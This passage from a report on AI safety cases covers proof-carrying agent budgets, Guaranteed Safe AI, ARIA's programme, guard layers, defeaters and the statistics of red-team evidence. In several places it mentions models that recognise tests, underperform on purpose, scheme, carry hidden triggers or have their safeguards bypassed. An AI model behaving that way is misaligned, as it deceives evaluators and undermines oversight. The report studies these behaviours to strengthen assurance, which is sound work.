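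The old Lean proofs remain correct, but they no longer guarantee a limit on what the family pays. If somebody uses the app to pay 300 euros when the Airlock's records show 1,900, the provider may charge 2,200 in total. The Airlock would not detect this, because the payment is missing from its register.

The tree identifies what to review only after somebody has learned of the change. A travel contract can run for 30 days, so the parties should require the provider to give notice of changes, and they should agree whether the agent may keep paying in the meantime. They could also use the method Matsakis describes and save the provider's published terms as an input to the argument, so that a program raises an alarm when the text changes. This would miss any change the provider made without updating its terms.

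### What the authors have built and tested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published formal definitions and machine-checked proofs in Lean 4, and anyone can rerun the checks. They also list the corresponding results in the paper with their assumptions, and document an implementation of the Airlock.

The paper reports no deployment or experiment. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so it does not show how often an agent would find a proof in time. An agent that cannot find one cannot act, even if the action is safe. The theorem would still hold if the Airlock rejected every request until the deadline, in which case the family would get its 300 euros back but would not get a holiday.

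The paper proposes measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs quickly enough, and what the finished work costs compared with other safeguards. A useful trial would also change a provider's rules halfway through and count how many of the affected contracts the engineers found.

*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a working prototype of a related idea, in which agents repair data pipelines and must pass checks inspired by proof-carrying code. The agents work on separate branches of the data, so a person can discard a bad repair before it affects anyone. Bookings and passport disclosures are harder to undo, so a trial of the travel contract should begin with simulated services and a made-up passport.

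## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models: how much can be formal

The family in the travel example could write down its limits because it wanted only one trip. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, receives requests for almost anything, and nobody has written a formula for "safe" that covers them all. The same explanation of how a virus enters a cell may help a student pass an exam or help somebody make a weapon.

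Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Others think such a model is infeasible, or would rather prove properties of the simpler software around the AI. Safety cases for general-purpose AI models currently consist mostly of test results and expert judgement, and reviewers need some way to weigh them.

### A proof relative to a world model

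Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of high-risk AI to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and how uncertain people are about them.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

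Suppose an AI system schedules household batteries on Great Britain's power grid. The world model would describe how demand, generation and the batteries change the grid's frequency. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz with a stated probability, and the verifier would check each schedule before the system used it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project that is writing safety specifications for this kind of system.

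Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger that is extremely hard for testers to detect, or the model might recognise a test and behave better during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

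*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Both doubt that anybody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough to prove an AI system safe. One proposed application is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only if the risk of harm is provably below a limit. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says this would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell. By comparison, a virus can take days to make a person ill, and a human body has trillions of cells.

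The specification may contain probabilities, so the proposal does not need a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe makes this point in reply to critics, who sometimes describe the proposal as a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about accuracy, because a proved limit of one in a million on the probability of failure is only as reliable as the world model used in the proof.

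A better reply is that the world model does not have to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to over-approximate where feasible, meaning it should include everything that can really happen and perhaps more. If demand on the grid never jumps by more than 1 gigawatt in a minute, a proof that allows for jumps of 2 gigawatts still holds, but the operator must keep extra batteries in reserve to cover the larger jumps.

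Over-approximation would be much more restrictive in biology. A model that allowed for every possible effect of an unfamiliar DNA sequence would have to treat most new sequences as dangerous, so the machine would block a lot of legitimate research. An over-approximation of human psychology is even harder to imagine. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asks for one, because an AI system that can manipulate people may be dangerous just to talk to. A model in which any sentence might persuade anyone of anything would certainly cover how people really respond, but it would rule out everything a chatbot could say.

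World models learned from data may extend the approach somewhat. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research that could measure how far a simplified learned model departs from the original. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe to use. Errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

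The approach therefore seems promising for grids, factories and supply chains, where engineers already have usable models. But nobody has shown how to build the world model or write the specification for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, with a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In the original plan, frontier AI and human experts would build a "gatekeeper" for each application (ARIA, 2025). The gatekeeper would contain a formal world model, safety specifications, and machine-learning components that propose actions and generate guarantees for them. Nine research teams began work on applications such as the power grid and business processes.

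The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Its funding call, open until 1 July 2026, was for teams to build and verify security-critical components and for others to attack them.

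Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The original thesis included the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but she says timely international agreement on them has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. One of its open questions is how far anyone can rely on the AI agents that do the formal work.

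The changes mean that the programme's main results will probably be verified software, such as the firewall Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, rather than a guarantee for a general-purpose model. They do not show that the theory is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Proving the parts around the model

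Bloomfield and Rushby consider Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. Engineers have justified very low failure rates only for systems they understood almost completely, and nobody understands a large trained model that well. They would therefore rely little or not at all on the model behaving well and surround it with simpler guards, much like the nuclear robot's safety wrapper. If engineers build the last guard conventionally and verify it thoroughly, the assurance case needs only weak assumptions about the AI.

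A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, supports the idea that a small verified part can protect a large system. According to Ammann, the programme's verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

For a coding agent, the guard could be a program that allows connections only to listed addresses. An engineer can write that rule as a formula and prove that the program enforces it, much as the Airlock enforces a travel budget. But the rule does not affect what the agent writes. A filter for dangerous text has to interpret language, so it will usually be another trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem with self-driving cars, whose guards need AI to recognise other vehicles. They recommend layering several different guards.

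Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 1,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a million results in a harmful answer that passes the filter. But if 5% of the model's failures come from a trick that also fools the filter, the figure is at least one in 20,000. Attackers look for such tricks, so a safety case that multiplies the two rates needs strong evidence that the failures are independent.

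Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards also need a clear requirement to enforce. "No connections to unlisted addresses" is much easier to define than "no harm", but somebody still has to argue that there are enough such rules. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They add that resilience doesn't help with an irreversible catastrophe, which is what worries Dalrymple and colleagues most.

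In practice, the two positions overlap. ARIA's gatekeeper is also a guard, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees may cover only some modules of a system. The positions differ mostly in how much of the world the guard has to model. It makes sense for auditors to accept proofs about access rights, budgets and network connections now, and to treat claims about the model's own behaviour as empirical.

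### Safety cases made of evaluations

Traditional safety cases depend on a design that people understood before they tested it, but developers of large models find out what a model can do after training it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for this situation. The paper sorts claims into three types, arguments into five, and evidence into seven families. Formal methods are one of these families, and the others are empirical tests, studies of a model's internal mechanisms, comparisons, expert opinion, data from operation, and results from simulations and other models.

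Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Such tasks often have no agreed list of right answers. A department could show that the AI does no worse than its human evaluators, but it may never have checked how good those evaluators were. Lee and colleagues note that this kind of comparison weakens the deductive part of a safety case. The company that supplies the model may also update it without asking the department, and the test results would then apply to a model that the department no longer uses.

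The templates come with proposed software tools. A builder would import test results and update the case, a validator would help regulators check it, and a registry would store approved versions. The tools would help people find missing evidence, but a completed template can still contain a weak argument.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises six objections to Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme (secretly pursue its own aims) because it lacked the necessary abilities. The evidence was almost entirely behavioural tests, and the reviewers doubted whether these measured the right things, covered enough situations and were strong enough for the claim. They also objected that DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests, as a type of evidence, could be enough to support such a serious claim.

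Nobody can yet formally analyse the whole model, as DeepMind could reply. But the reviewers also list operational experience, design rationale, checks on the development process and independent assessment, and a company can provide at least some of these for a large model.

### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a method for assurance cases in general. Like Rushby's 2013 paper, it separates the reasoning, which a machine can check, from the evidence for the argument's lowest-level claims.

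Take the claim that a model cannot give attackers significant help in breaking into computers. A developer might support it with three claims:

- The model failed a set of hacking tasks.
- An attacker would need help with at least one of those tasks.
- The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.

Even if all three are true, the top claim does not follow, because the developer may have tested an earlier version. A reviewer can find this gap without looking at the test results, and so can a solver, as in the car example. This part of a safety case can therefore be formal even when the evidence is not.

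It is easy to make an argument logically valid, though. The developer could do so here by adding the claim "The model gives attackers no help in any other way". The difficulty would then be in supporting that claim, for which there may be no evidence.

In Assurance 2.0, the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a weak model fails a hacking task 95% of the time, and a dangerous one fails it 90% of the time because the task is very hard. A failure may look reassuring in a report, but it does little to show which of the two models was tested.

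Reviewers also look for defeaters. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds in the GSN standard. A rebuttal is evidence against the claim itself, such as a case where a user broke into a company with the model's help. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as signs in a log that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The results of the hacking tasks would then be weak evidence, though the claim might still be true.

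The developer has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or record what remains as residual doubt. Developers tend to look for support for their own claims, and an explicit search for defeaters counters this habit. The aim is a case that no credible new information would overturn. Few developers could honestly claim this for a model whose abilities people are still discovering, so the list of residual doubts may be the most informative part of the case.

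### How much a clean red-team result is worth

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), red-teaming is effective at finding weaknesses but sometimes misses them, and is particularly difficult where several AI agents interact. A discovered weakness is easy to interpret, but it is harder to say what a safety case gains when the red team finds nothing.

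Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this. She compares a model that responds harmfully to a share *p* of the test prompts with a safer one that does so half as often. If *n* independent prompts all produce harmless answers, the odds that the model is the more harmful one are multiplied by

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. With *p* at 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the more harmful one by about 0.07, so a reviewer who started at 50% would drop to about 7%. With *p* at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the same reviewer would drop only to about 44%.

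| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts needed to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The largest suite she examined has 2,100 items. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs the figures in the last column.

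The numbers depend on how much safer the safer model is assumed to be. If it were only 10% less harmful than the worse one, a tenfold reduction at a harm rate of 1% would need about 2,280 clean prompts instead of 458. Kaur acknowledges that the true harm rates are mostly unknown, so the table is better for planning a test than for calculating how safe a model is.

A skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than a fixed list. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would reduce the odds only to two thirds. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to show that a red team is useful. The developer also has to estimate how often the same methods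 would succeed against an acceptable model, and try them on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the results.

Developers can easily overstate the number of trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five answers to each prompt. A reader therefore cannot work out how often a single answer was harmful, which is what matters to a user.

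Even a very large test with no failures is weak evidence of safety if its prompts differ from those in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. She had no large collection of real attacks, so her result does not show that the benchmark prompts are unlike those attacks. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, addresses the problem by repeating the whole procedure for each deployment. Its safety-case template lists defeaters and monitoring duties, and requires a new certification whenever the model, prompt, resources or rules change.

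A safety case also has to compare a model's harmful answers with what people could do using ordinary tools such as a web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure this baseline. Without it, a safety case cannot show how much danger the model adds.

### Confidence as a number

Once each piece of evidence has a weight, one could try to calculate a single confidence figure for the whole case. Barrett and colleagues tried this in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), applying Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but the attempt helped improve the case. They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

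Graydon and Holloway raised a more general objection in 2017, after reviewing techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Supporters of these techniques usually presented an example with a plausible result, but had not tested whether the numbers were trustworthy in practice. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible results, and concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to approve critical systems.

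The formula used to combine confidence in separate claims can change the result considerably. Suppose a claim depends on ten lower claims, and experts are 95% confident in each. The average is 95%. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 60%. Under ScenicProver's worst-case rule, it is 50%. Averaging is the most dangerous of the three. If experts have 99% confidence in nine claims and the tenth has no support, the average is still 89%, although the top claim is unsupported.

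Checking the logic first prevents the last mistake, because a reviewer then knows that all ten claims are necessary, but it does not improve the 95% figures. ScenicProver's bounds come partly from counted simulations, whereas an expert's 95% confidence that "the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could" is not based on any such count.

Confidence numbers can still be useful inside a team. If one expert gives a claim 60% and another gives it 95%, they have a reason to compare what they know. Executives also have to make a decision, and a word such as "high" may hide the same disagreement. But Graydon and Holloway's objection is strong enough that a regulator should not base approval of a model on whether its overall confidence number exceeds a threshold. The regulator can learn more from the weakest claims and the unanswered defeaters.

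Barrett and colleagues also used language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. Using models makes the process easier to repeat but does not make the estimates accurate, and models trained on similar data may agree because they share a mistake.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the reviews' strengths and problems by topic.

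DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real quality problems, but they also made things up. Some of their comments were too general to help the people writing the case, so human reviewers were still needed.

All four models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well do better. The scores also don't measure whether a review catches critical errors, such as a test of the wrong model version. An auditor needs to know this, because a coherent and informative review can still miss such an error.

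Kaur's reasoning about red teams also applies here. Before a company cites "the AI reviewer found no serious flaw" as evidence, it should plant flaws in some assurance cases and count how many the reviewer finds. It should also count how often the reviewer reports serious flaws in sound cases, because a model that makes the same general complaints about every case would be credited with finding many of the planted flaws, yet its reviews would be useless as evidence.
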